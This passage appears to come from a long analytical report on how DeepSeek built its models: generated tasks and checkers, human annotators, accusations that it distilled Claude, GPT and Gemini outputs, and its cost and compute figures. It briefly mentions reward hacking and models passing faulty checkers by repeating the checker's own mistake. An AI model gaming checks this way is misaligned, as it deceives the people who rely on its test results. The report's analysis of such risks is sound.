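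#### Search tasks

For the search tasks, one agent picked an obscure subject from the web, researched it and wrote a question with a reference answer. Several other agents tried to answer it. A verification agent, which could also search the web, then checked all the answers repeatedly. DeepSeek kept the question only if the reference answer was right and every attempted answer was wrong.

Selecting questions that every model gets wrong is a good way to find hard ones, but it also favours questions with a faulty answer key. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, and all the attempts fail on 20% of the questions whose keys are right. Attempts will almost never match a wrong key. Without further checks, the share of wrong keys among the remaining questions would be

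0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 21%.

If the verification agent catches nine out of ten wrong keys, the share falls to about 2.6%. The quality of this dataset therefore depends heavily on the agent. DeepSeek doesn't report the agent's error rate or mention any human checking of the questions.

#### Generated environments

The general tasks come closest to training without human material. Given a category such as travel planning, an agent collects information from the web and stores it in a database. It writes tools for looking up that information, then creates a simple task, along with one program that solves it and another that checks the solution. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises either program until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder and repeats the process, adding tools when necessary.

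One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The second day's limits on meals and tickets depend on the price of that day's hotel. A solver must search a huge number of combinations, but the checker only looks up a few prices and ratings. A model can therefore set problems that it usually fails to solve. On a sample of 50 tasks, the model that generated them succeeded on 12% of first attempts, and GPT-5 succeeded on 62%.

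DeepSeek kept only tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments. This filter removes impossible tasks, but not every faulty one. The same agent writes the task, the solution and the checker, so the solution and the checker can contain the same misreading of the task. The checker would then accept the wrong solution, and a model could pass by making the same mistake.

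DeepSeek tested whether skill at these tasks carries over to others by taking V3.2 after supervised fine-tuning and applying reinforcement learning using only the generated general tasks. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, three benchmarks that test tool use in settings such as customer service and whose environments it had not trained on. An experimental version trained by reinforcement learning only on search and code did not improve its scores on these benchmarks.

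This is the best evidence that DeepSeek's generated environments teach generally useful skills. It doesn't show that they are as good as human-designed environments, because DeepSeek didn't train a model on those for comparison. The finished V3.2 also trailed the best closed models on these benchmarks, scoring 38.0% on MCP-Mark against 50.9% for GPT-5.

#### The cost of faulty tasks

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorkFactory*, measured the effect of faults in generated tasks, which DeepSeek had not measured. They produced 112,686 tasks, such as choosing a supplier from a set of quotations, covering 612 occupations. Models planned, wrote and reviewed the tasks, starting from descriptions of occupations, lists of skills and real professional documents.

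A common fault was missing or contradictory information. In one example, a supplier's quotation left out a freight charge of $0.15 a carton, so costs couldn't be compared fairly. To catch such faults, one model attempted each task using only what a worker would see and reported anything that stopped it from finishing. Another model fixed the faults, and a further review checked that the fixes hadn't given away the answer or removed the difficult part.

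Careful planning and repair together raised the trained model's rating on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, by 81 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, it would beat the version without them about 61% of the time. Using a stronger teacher to demonstrate the same tasks added 235 points, or a win rate of about 79%. So faults in generated tasks do noticeable harm, and models can repair some of them without human help, but the quality of the demonstrations mattered more. These models learned by imitating a teacher, and a faulty check could do more damage in reinforcement learning.

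### DeepSeek's annotators

DeepSeek employed annotators while it was automating their work. The V3.2 paper lists 27 people under "Data Annotation", all of whom are also listed as contributors to R1. That is not many fewer than the roughly 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT.

At five minutes per item, 27 people working full-time could make over 580,000 judgements in a year. They could have checked all of R1's roughly 200,000 general examples and marked all 106,000 safety responses in about six months. Human labelling on that scale was therefore well within DeepSeek's means, though this doesn't establish that it happened.

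V4's author list has no annotation section and includes none of the 27 names in the same form. DeepSeek may have needed fewer annotators by then, moved the work to contractors, or changed whom it credits. It still says in the V4 model card that its researchers produce question-and-answer pairs partly by hand.

The company has also looked for labellers with specialist knowledge. Wang reported in *DeepSeek job ads call for interns to label medical data* that it was offering 500 yuan, or about $70, a day to interns with medical training. They would work on data for diagnostic tools four days a week in Beijing, and needed to know how to write Python code and prompts. At least 300 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek's models by then. It makes sense to keep paying for labels in medicine, because mistakes are dangerous and a program can't easily check a diagnosis.

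Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (March 2026) listed an "Agent Data Evaluation Expert" among 17 openings at DeepSeek. A job title is thin evidence, but this one suggests that DeepSeek wanted people to assess agent data even though models were generating much of it.

### Spending by frontier developers

American developers were buying human data on a much larger scale. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, a labelling company that works for several leading developers, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024, and that its competitor Scale AI had $870 million. Mercor, which recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers to train models, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, a rate of about $550 million a year.

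DeepSeek hasn't published what it spends on annotation, so a direct comparison isn't possible, and differences in wages would distort one anyway. Mercor put its average pay at about $85 an hour, or $680 for an eight-hour day, nearly ten times the daily pay DeepSeek offered its medical interns. Interns are not experienced specialists, but a much smaller labelling budget in China could still buy a lot of labels.

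The American spending shows that well-informed buyers thought human expertise was worth paying for after R1 appeared, but it doesn't prove that they needed it to stay ahead. They may have paid a high price for a small improvement, which is reasonable for a company with plenty of money and close competitors. Still, V4.1-Flash trails Opus 5 most clearly on tasks that need expert scientific knowledge, where one would expect expert labels to help. American developers' larger models and computing budgets could also explain that gap.

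### What DeepSeek removed, moved and kept

DeepSeek removed a good deal of routine human labelling. V3 rated the answers used to train R1 to be helpful, V2.5 wrote test cases for programming contest problems, and a verifier model eventually graded proofs without human experts. For these tasks, the weak version of Premise 2 is well supported.

Other human work moved earlier in the process. People now write a principle or mark a sample of proofs, and a model applies their judgement to far more cases than they could handle themselves. Each human label therefore has more influence, and a mistake in one can spread further. Much of the remaining checking relies on GitHub fixes and contest submissions, which cost DeepSeek little because people had produced them for their own reasons.

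People continued to check the accuracy of general answers for R1, and DeepSeek sought medical students to label clinical data. Experts also still help to evaluate the models. Domain experts built the tests for V4's Codeforces evaluation, and mathematicians marked the final proofs of DeepSeekMath-V2. The main unknown is how many of the safety labels and V4's "minimal" annotations people produced. Even if they produced all of them, DeepSeek used some paid labelling but little compared with the American developers.

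## Whether the data came from rival models

DeepSeek had models do much of the work that other companies pay people for. If some of those models belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, DeepSeek was relying on human labelling that its rivals had bought, and Premise 3 is false. People have accused DeepSeek of using rivals' models in this way since December 2024.

The accusation that DeepSeek relied on a rival model's outputs includes three claims: that people at DeepSeek collected the outputs, that the company trained on them, and that this made its models much better. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first claim.

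### V3 and ChatGPT

Soon after DeepSeek released V3, users noticed that it often called itself ChatGPT. A month after the release, Fortune (2025) reported that rumours that DeepSeek had distilled other models had been circulating since V3 came out.

A language model's only source for its own name is text. By July 2024, V3-Base's knowledge cutoff, many web pages contained conversations with ChatGPT, so the accidental contamination that DeepSeek acknowledges could easily have led the model to call itself ChatGPT. Deliberate training on ChatGPT's answers could also have caused the mistake, although a developer doing this secretly would have had good reason to delete the name from the data.

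The fact that V3 calls itself ChatGPT is only weak evidence that DeepSeek deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's answers, as long as the mistake is likely either way. Suppose someone initially puts the chance of deliberate training at 50%. They guess that such training would lead the model to call itself ChatGPT with a probability of 80%, and that web pages alone would cause the same mistake with a probability of 60%. Learning that V3 does call itself ChatGPT should then raise their estimate to only 57%. Other guesses would give different results.

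The mistake also doesn't show how much of the training data came from rival models. A model can learn a name from very few examples, and learning it doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

### OpenAI's accusation of January 2025

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI said it was working with Microsoft to identify attempts to distill its models and was closing the accounts responsible. When Fortune asked for evidence about DeepSeek specifically, OpenAI declined to give details. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

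The most specific claim from this period comes from Microsoft. According to Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek were taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, the interface programs use to send requests to its models. If Microsoft identified these people correctly, they took the data early enough that it could have influenced V3 or R1.

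"Large volumes" could also describe benchmarking, because DeepSeek compares its models with OpenAI's on dozens of benchmarks, which takes many requests. The prompts would probably reveal the purpose, since questions from a published test look quite different from hundreds of thousands of new training questions. Without the prompts, outsiders have to trust the interpretation of Microsoft and OpenAI, and OpenAI competes with DeepSeek.

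### DeepSeek's reply to the referees

DeepSeek gave its clearest answer during Nature's peer review of the R1 paper. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, but acknowledged that the base model's web data contained AI-generated text.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That standard is fair but not very demanding, since papers on language models seldom prove what was missing from their training data. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them. Tunstall's argument is more useful for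 Premise 3 because it addresses whether DeepSeek needed the data and doesn't rely on the company's honesty.

The denial is also limited to reasoning examples, so it leaves open whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to write ordinary answers, such as emails and essays, or to grade answers. It doesn't mention Anthropic or Google, and it doesn't cover the data that trained V2.5, the older model that wrote general examples for V3.

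The benchmark scores give some independent support to the denial. R1-Zero was far better than GPT-4o at competition mathematics, so it can't have got that ability by imitating GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 was good enough to imitate, but OpenAI showed users only a summary of its reasoning. DeepSeek could have collected o1's final solutions, but training on short solutions seems to help much less than training on full traces, judging by V3's results with condensed answers. The experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model older than o1, also supports the denial.

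If OpenAI is right and DeepSeek trained V3 on many of GPT-4o's answers, that would explain some of V3's skill in conversation and perhaps some of R1's, because V3 wrote general examples and judged answers for R1. Those answers might also have given V3-Base more step-by-step solutions for reinforcement learning to build on. But they would not explain most of R1-Zero's improvement in mathematics during training.

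### R1-0528 and Gemini

In May 2025, DeepSeek released R1-0528, an updated version of R1. Sam Paech, an Australian developer who builds benchmarks for language models, compared the words and phrases that various models overuse and found that the new version resembled Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's.

A model's writing style is better evidence that it was trained on a rival's output than its use of the rival's name. Any web page about chatbots may mention ChatGPT, but a model would need to train on a good deal of another model's writing to pick up its preferences among thousands of ordinary words. Kou and colleagues found that models nearly always picked up the word "wait" from training data, which also suggests that verbal habits are a reasonable clue to what a model was trained on.

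But the clue doesn't show how the text reached DeepSeek. The company may have requested it from Gemini, found it in a public dataset, or got it from another model trained on Gemini's output. Two models may also write alike because their developers reward similar things.

A small amount of data can change a model's style, as DeepSeek's cold-start set changed R1's tone. Kou and colleagues' results also showed that style is a poor guide to ability. Paech's comparison makes it more likely that DeepSeek used some Gemini text in 2025, but it can't show that this text improved R1-0528's reasoning.

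### The February 2026 reports

OpenAI raised the subject again in February 2026 in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, titled *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*. Yusuf Mahmood, who later testified to the committee, wrote that in it OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models* quotes a passage about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and others. These accusations concern DeepSeek's general conduct, not one model.

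Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share was therefore less than 1%, although headlines often put its name first.

Anthropic described what DeepSeek's requests were for:

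- Some asked Claude to take a finished answer and write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it.
- Some asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, as a reward model does.
- Some asked for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, for example about dissidents. Anthropic thought these were probably for training DeepSeek's models to avoid such subjects.

Account records are the best kind of evidence available because they can show who sent a request, when, and what it said. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. The described prompts are also hard to explain as ordinary benchmarking, because comparing two models' scores doesn't require inventing a line of reasoning for a finished answer.

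However, Anthropic did not publish the records, and it has an interest in how people read them. It sells a competing product and supports restricting exports of AI chips to China, and it argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions. These interests are a reason to want an outside check, though they don't make the counts wrong. SCSP, a Washington think tank that is itself worried about distillation, describes such figures in its October 2026 report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* as provider-reported allegations that nobody has independently verified.

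Anthropic doesn't say when DeepSeek's exchanges took place or which model they helped to train. The most likely candidates are V3.2, from December 2025, and V4, from April 2026. Both used reward models that graded answers against rubrics, and Claude's grades would have been useful for building or checking them. R1 is much less likely, because DeepSeek released it 13 months before Anthropic disclosed the exchanges.

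Whether 150,000 exchanges is a lot depends on how they were used. For pre-training, they would be a negligible amount of text. For fine-tuning, they would be nearly a fifth as many examples as R1's set contained, and about five times the 31,600 mathematics examples that raised the score of OpenThoughts' 7-billion-parameter model by 20 points. As grades, they would be more than half as many as the 264,000 judgments that V3 generated for R1's helpfulness reward model. But the exchanges were divided among several purposes, and the political ones would not have raised benchmark scores. A well-chosen 150,000 could have noticeably improved a weak model, but DeepSeek's models were already strong by then and probably had less to gain.

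### The US government's accusations

The US government took up the accusation in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that foreign actors, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he added that the copies don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities but are similar enough to sell at a lower price. The State Department then sent a cable telling American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. TechRadar reported that the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

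The most sweeping accusation came on 8 September from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, and concludes that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' work. It also says that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data from American models, and that the well-known $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring that data.

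The advisory's section on DeepSeek contains no records, sample prompts or counts. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time for the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025.

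The agencies may have meant the whole series of V3 and R1 models, including updates that DeepSeek released later in 2025. That would make the list more plausible, and its inclusion of Gemini 2.5 Pro would fit Paech's observation about R1-0528. But the advisory specifically mentions the R1 "released in early 2025", and most of the list isn't evidence about that model.

The list of skills that DeepSeek supposedly took covers legal work, creative and professional writing, question answering, coaching and agentic tasks. It doesn't include mathematics or competition programming, and the closest item to reasoning is writing with the help of a draft chain of thought. R1-Zero was bad at most of these skills, and DeepSeek had to add them afterwards. If the list is right, rival models helped make DeepSeek's models good assistants, and the results that made R1 famous came from elsewhere.

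The scale and sophistication of the campaigns don't establish the agencies' inference that distillation is the core of the companies' work, because a company could gain little from millions of requests or a lot from a few thousand. "Billions of tokens" also covers a very wide range. A few billion would match R1's whole fine-tuning set in size and could have been important in post-training, but would be negligible next to V3-Base's pre-training data.

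Intelligence agencies often have evidence they can't publish, and they may well know more about DeepSeek than the advisory reveals. Because readers can't see that evidence, the advisory deserves some weight as the considered view of three agencies, but less than published records. The errors in the dates are another reason for caution.

### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic released much larger figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

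| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
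| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given | |

DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges average about 864,000 a day. That daily average exceeds the number of examples in R1's entire fine-tuning set and is over three times Moonshot's, though Anthropic may have observed DeepSeek during an unusually busy two weeks. The February figure of 150,000 is out of date as evidence that DeepSeek made little use of Claude. SCSP's report, for example, uses it to rank DeepSeek last of four companies.

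According to Anthropic, DeepSeek obtained full reasoning traces from Claude Opus, which Anthropic normally shows to customers only in summary. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek passed some customers' coding requests to Claude without telling them and used Claude's replies as training data. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the customer data. The investigation suggests that Chinese officials took the allegation about customer data seriously, though it does not confirm it.

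The 12.1 million exchanges include those in which DeepSeek passed a customer's request to Claude, whether or not DeepSeek later trained on them. Coding agents also make many requests for a single task. If a typical task took 50 exchanges, 12.1 million exchanges would cover about 240,000 tasks, still nearly three times the 85,000 agent tasks that DeepSeek reported for V3.2.

This also affects Premise 1, because anyone who tested a DeepSeek model that July through the company's own service and one of the affected coding tools may have been measuring Claude. Tests on downloaded copies of a model don't have this problem.

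Anthropic doesn't name the DeepSeek model that benefited. The July exchanges came too late for the V4 preview but in time for the finished V4-Pro in August or V4.1-Flash in September. V4.1-Flash is the more interesting possibility because DeepSeek attributed essentially all of that model's post-training gains to better synthesized data and environments. If Claude wrote much of that data, the model is still a success for synthetic data, but Anthropic deserves part of the credit.

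Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. This makes a large effect on DeepSeek's models plausible but can't establish one, because the effect depends on how good the student model already is and what else it trains on.

### GPT-6 Astra and the October update

The latest accusation is that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. The Information reported this on 28 October 2026 in *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs*. According to a Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), they relied on it "heavily", and the sources were people with direct knowledge of the matter. The next day, the Thai news site RYT9 reported that OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had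 not commented.

The accusation is about V4.1-Flash-1017, the 17 October update. OpenAI released Astra in early September, which left DeepSeek almost no time to use it for the original V4.1-Flash but about six weeks for the update. Six weeks was long enough to collect Astra's answers and fine-tune on them, since generating all of R1's fine-tuning data took the equivalent of about ten hours on 512 GPUs.

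Anonymous sources can know things that no outsider could discover, including what a company did with the outputs it collected, so they are potentially better evidence of training than account records. But readers can't judge the sources' motives or how much they saw, and "heavily" doesn't specify an amount. OpenAI's own records support the claim about Moonshot more directly. In a post of 30 September, OpenAI traced much of a distillation campaign that began in July to people linked to Moonshot, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

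V4.1-Flash rose from 40 to 45 points on Artificial Analysis's index in October, which roughly limits how much Astra could have added. Even if Astra's outputs produced the whole gain, the model had reached 40 without them. The index may miss some of the improvement, particularly on long agent tasks, but it doesn't support the idea that V4.1-Flash is essentially a copy of Astra.

### The Chinese government's position and the law

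The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry used those words after the September advisory. The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) add that the advisory provided no evidence, and they cite the ministry's July statement that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

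This is partly right, since distillation is a standard method, as the advisory and Anthropic both say. The comparison with American companies is weaker, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly allows others to distill it, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China. SCSP therefore treats authorization as the key distinction.

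Breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime. A provider can close the account and perhaps sue for breach of contract, though suing a company in another country is difficult. A copyright claim is uncertain because American law protects only works with a human author. A trade-secrets claim might be stronger if someone has extracted reasoning that the provider deliberately hides. Using fraud or theft to get access would be a crime regardless of what anyone did with the answers. The commerce ministry could therefore be right that distillation itself breaks no law, even if Anthropic is right about everything DeepSeek did.

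None of this affects Premise 3, because a model that learned from Claude depends on Claude just as much whether or not its developer had permission.

### What the accusations would change if true

Answers written by Claude or Astra are synthetic data. If DeepSeek trained on them, as alleged, and its models improved, that is further evidence that training on generated data works (Premise 2), but it also weakens the claim that DeepSeek managed without a frontier model (Premise 3).

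Anyone who believes, as the American agencies do, that distillation is the core of China's AI development must also accept that model-generated data is extremely effective, and so can't dismiss synthetic data as a poor substitute for real data. Those who cite V4.1-Flash as proof that a developer can generate all the data it needs should say which models generated the data.

The use of Claude as a grader matters more than its small share of the February count suggests, because it gives DeepSeek the results of Anthropic's spending on human raters and written principles. When V3 judges answers for R1 instead, DeepSeek is using preferences that its own model has learned.

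A developer can use a rival's outputs without depending on them. DeepSeek may have asked Claude to grade answers for convenience, when V3.2 would have done the job nearly as well. Guha and colleagues found that the most capable teacher is not always the most useful. To measure dependence, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the rival's outputs, and compare the results.

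Outsiders could come close to testing whether R1 depended on rival models' outputs by repeating its training with only their own data and checking whether the result matched R1. V3-Base is available to download, DeepSeek has described the training method, and all the computing after pre-training cost about $294,000. Ring-Zero, a trillion-parameter model trained in much the same way as R1-Zero, is a partial test with a different base model. Its success in mathematics supports Tunstall's view that the method works without copied reasoning. Neither experiment could remove the chatbot answers in the web data used to pre-train the base model.

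The same test isn't possible for V4.1-Flash, because DeepSeek hasn't released the data and environments behind its gains. Claude and Astra can't have been among the teachers in the model's final stage of on-policy distillation, because customers of closed models can't get the probabilities that DeepSeek's method needs. But their text could still have been used to train those teachers, or to supply tasks and grades at earlier stages.

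Trends in the gap between American and Chinese models don't settle the question either. SCSP estimates that the gap on Epoch AI's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. It warns that the narrowing doesn't establish a cause, and it acknowledges Chinese engineering gains. Most of the narrowing happened before 2025, and the main evidence that DeepSeek distilled rival models in that period is Microsoft's unpublished observation.

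Premise 3 is therefore much more secure for some models than for others. It very probably holds for R1-Zero's gains in mathematics, which no available teacher could easily have supplied. It probably holds for most of R1's reasoning too, but there is real doubt about whether it holds for the general conversational skills of V3 and R1. DeepSeek more likely than not trained its late-2026 models on some of Claude's outputs, given the size and detail of Anthropic's report. How much those outputs contributed is unknown, and DeepSeek makes its boldest claims about synthetic data for these models.

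## What the evidence implies for the moats of frontier developers

People came to believe Premise 4, that other developers could repeat DeepSeek's method, in large part because of two cost figures from DeepSeek. The company estimated that the computing for V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, and that the computing to turn V3-Base into R1 cost $294,000. Both figures leave out most of the cost of building such a model.

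### What the cost figures include

DeepSeek counted GPU-hours and assumed a rent of $2 for each:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: generating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: remaining training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
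| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The $294,000 covers only the three R1 rows, so it leaves out pre-training.

Rental prices are a fair way to estimate the cost of a single training run, but a company that buys its chips pays much more up front. V3 trained on 2,048 GPUs for about eight weeks. If each GPU cost $30,000, buying them would cost about $61 million, not including buildings, networking or electricity.

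The figures also leave out failed experiments, such as DeepSeek's attempts at reinforcement learning on small models. This omission is large because, according to Epoch AI, AI companies spend most of their computing on experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai, two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

The $294,000 figure also excludes staff pay. Epoch AI puts a junior DeepSeek researcher's pay at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so $294,000 would employ about two of them for a year. A hundred would cost $10–20 million a year, more than V3's final training run.

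The prices are therefore a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent, but they better reflect what a follower might spend, since a company that copies a published recipe can skip some of the failures. It still needs the chips and people who know how to use them.

### Computing power

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per training token, gives a similar figure for V3-Base's pre-training:

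6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10^25 operations, ten times as many as R1's, but calls this a speculative guess. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little computing afterwards. If the guess is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, R1 needed from a third to a thirtieth of o1's computing. Part of the difference came from timing, because DeepSeek released V3 seven months after GPT-4o, and developers in general had learned to get more from each operation by then.

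DeepSeek showed that a company could approach the frontier of January 2025 with far less computing than the leader had probably used. It did not show that computing had stopped mattering, because a richer competitor can adopt the same methods and still have more chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing as China, and considers this the country's real advantage, more than a few months' lead in research.

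DeepSeek itself seems to have wanted better chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published in November 2026, examines the parameters of models that anyone can download. Training starts from random values that leave traces in the finished model. Chip generations produce slightly different numerical patterns, so the investigators looked for hardware that would reproduce the traces. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules restrict from export to China. The companies' earlier models matched the older Hopper generation.

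For V4-Flash, the investigators confirmed the match on a physical Blackwell chip. They acknowledge that the method identifies only the hardware that created the initial values, and that they are inferring the same hardware did the training. The method also can't distinguish smuggled chips from chips rented abroad. If the inference is right, DeepSeek's 2026 models are not examples of what a company can do with inferior hardware.

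### Training know-how

In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing could keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and training on the leader's outputs. Any of these closes the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the leader. If a new method doubles the efficiency of both companies, the leader still has ten times as much effective computing.

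Epoch AI thinks richer companies probably innovate faster than DeepSeek, even though invention looks like DeepSeek's strength. DeepSeek's attention mechanism and GRPO both save computing, and a shortage of computing gives a company good reason to gamble on unusual designs. But testing whether an idea works on large models takes a lot of computing, and some innovations save more the larger the training run. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI also notes that reasoning models came from OpenAI.

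A result is often quick to copy once someone has shown it is possible. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival within seven months from only a general outline. The rival scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI has also heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

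DeepSeek made copying easier still by publishing R1's training method in detail. Ring-Zero and the OpenThoughts models show that others could use such methods successfully. Premise 4 is therefore well supported for what DeepSeek published, provided a developer already has a strong base model or will accept a small one. But American companies could read the same papers, so publication weakened everyone's advantage in know-how, including DeepSeek's.

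What DeepSeek hasn't published may now matter more, because a competitor can't recreate V4.1-Flash's training data and environments by reading about them.

### A strong model's outputs

Epoch AI considers training on a rival's outputs the most promising option for a developer short of computing power. It estimates that this could reduce the computing power needed by several times, but probably not by ten times. If it reduced the follower's needs fourfold and left the leader's unchanged, a leader with ten times the computing power would have an effective advantage of only 2.5 times.

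The estimate rests on rough evidence. DeepSeek's student models needed several times less pre-training compute than their GPQA Diamond scores would suggest, and orders of magnitude less than their MATH scores would suggest. Such a large difference between tests suggests that the saving is much smaller for general ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements contributed to that. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only about 56% of the time.

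DeepSeek fine-tuned its student models on text, although Epoch AI says they learned from the teacher's full probabilities. The use of text makes the example more relevant to closed models, but this text included complete reasoning traces, which developers of closed models normally hide.

#### The case that rivals' outputs hardly matter

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a blog post from June 2026, makes the best case on the other side. Its writer works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself trains on other models' outputs, and so has practical experience of the method and some interest in defending it. The post argues that copied outputs only give a model a good start, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, which another company's text can't replace.

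A developer can also replace the initial reasoning traces copied from another model with its own model's answers, filtered by rejection sampling. This takes some extra computing, but R1-Zero learned to reason without copied traces. The harder problems are building varied environments, preventing reward hacking and coping with unreliable verifiers. A company has to solve these for itself, so losing access to Claude or GPT would not slow it down much.

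In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers contributed a larger share of final performance before developers scaled up reinforcement learning. He adds that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came out too late to have taught Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, two of the strongest Chinese models. Finding good prompts and environments is often harder than getting answers to them.

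Lambert thinks a frontier model's answers are very useful when a developer moves into a new field, such as research-level physics. Reinforcement learning has little to reinforce when the model can't solve any of the field's problems, so a few thousand good solutions would help a great deal. Frontier developers' outputs are therefore likely to be most useful to rivals where the frontier developers are furthest ahead.

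Lambert also discounts Anthropic's report that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, because there were very few samples. Anthropic's later count for DeepSeek was about 80 times its first, which weakens this point.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, give distillation more weight. They divide Chinese capabilities into those from domestic chips, talent and data, and those derived from the United States, such as smuggled chips, bought training environments and copied outputs. They single out distillation as plausibly significant and comparatively easy to stop. Their disagreement with the Zyphra author is mostly about what would happen if American companies did stop it, and no one has observed that yet.

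Closed models are no longer the only good sources of synthetic training data. Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. A developer that lost access to Claude could do the same with the best open model, which is only months behind Claude in ability. Exclusive access to a strong model's outputs is therefore a moat only until somebody releases a comparable open model.

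### Human-labelled data

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* also treats buying human data as a kind of distillation. American developers in effect distill the experts whose solutions they buy, while Chinese developers distill the American models because models are cheaper and easier to work with than experts.

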